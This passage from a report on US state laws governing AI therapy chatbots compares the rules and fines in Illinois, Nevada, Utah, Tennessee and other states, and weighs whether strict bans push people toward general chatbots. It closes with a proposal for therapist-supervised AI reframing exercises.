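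Other states have set different limits. The table draws on the text of the Illinois law and the comparison in Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, which comes from the maker of a wellbeing app. The rules as described don't specifically address reframing, so the last column shows how they would probably apply to a public reframing tool that doesn't claim to be therapy.

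| State | Main rule | Largest fine per violation | A public reframing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | $10,000 | Probably allowed as self-help |
| Nevada | AI may not claim to be a therapist, or be specifically programmed to do a mental health professional's work | $15,000 | Unclear |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal, but must disclose that they are AI and may not sell what users type | $2,500 | Allowed, with these protections |
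| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Allowed, if the advertising is honest |

Nevada is the hardest case. It bans systems programmed to provide services that would be professional care "if provided by a natural person" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A therapist who helps a client with a thought record is providing professional care, but a friend or teacher who does the same probably isn't, and a developer can't easily know which of them a court would compare a system to. Nevada also bars therapists from using AI directly with patients, though they may use it for administrative support, according to Orrick.

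More states joined them in 2026. Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law in June, Moen reports, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Colorado's law took effect on 12 August and also restricts how licensed therapists use AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Maine has also banned AI from providing therapy. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho, like Tennessee, prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

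*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), from November, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" is too strong for Tennessee, where Moen describes the law as a single sentence about advertising. A developer can offer the same chatbot there if it is described honestly. Lopopolo (2026) points out in *U.S. states are all over the map* that a product can be legal in one state and illegal in the next.

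California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill, wanted AI to be able to handle administration and support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. A reframing exercise between sessions does both, because it prepares material for the clinician's next session by talking to the client about their thoughts.

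Moen notes that the United States has no federal statute on AI therapy. Separate medical device rules in the United States and Britain depend largely on what a maker says its product is for, so a thought record sold as a treatment for depression is more likely to count as a medical device than the same record sold for everyday worries. Lamm and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act classes health interventions based on language models as high-risk and requires human oversight. That would suit the Stockholm arrangement better than the Illinois law does, because the Act starts from how people supervise the system.

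### Do strict rules leave people without help?

The main objection to strict laws is that many people can't get a therapist. Waiting lists for social anxiety treatment in Sweden are longer than six months, according to the Stockholm trial's registration. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports the argument that chatbots can help where there are too few professionals. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people already use these tools and are "not going back".

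If she is right, a ban on therapy chatbots may mostly change which chatbot people use. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* notes that people already use general-purpose chatbots for cognitive behavioural exercises. Nevada's rule applies to systems specifically programmed for mental health care, so it doesn't cover those chatbots. A company that builds a reframing tool with clinicians' advice, a fixed end to each session and a rule for handling crises could therefore face more legal risk than one whose chatbot will discuss anything for hours.

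The specialised tool isn't always better, though the objection assumes it is. The public therapy chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested often responded badly to warning signs, and ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT. Users might lose little if products like these were banned, and they would still have access to workbooks and online courses. In the Stockholm trial, people who worked through the course alone improved about as much as those who received feedback, so a person on a waiting list could get that help today without AI.

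But some people won't finish a course alone. Of the participants without feedback, 45 per cent completed the final questionnaire, compared with 55 per cent of those with it. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the Japanese trial found one in the same direction. A short exercise with a model's suggestions may well be better for someone who would otherwise give up, or spend the evening asking a general chatbot whether a friend is sick of them.

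To check whether the bans push people towards general chatbots, researchers could survey residents of Illinois and neighbouring states about where they look for help. They would also need to ask about therapists, workbooks and friends, because someone who stops using a therapy chatbot might turn to any of these.

Lawmakers could keep the ban on unsupervised AI therapy and still let a licensed therapist assign a fixed reframing exercise. The therapist would have to tell clients that a model writes the suggestions, read the completed records on an agreed schedule, and arrange for someone to respond quickly if a client mentions suicide. The developer would have to show that the software reliably detects such messages. Under this rule, the person waiting to hear from Ruth could fill in the record on Thursday evening, and a therapist who knows about their other friendships could ask about it the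 next week.
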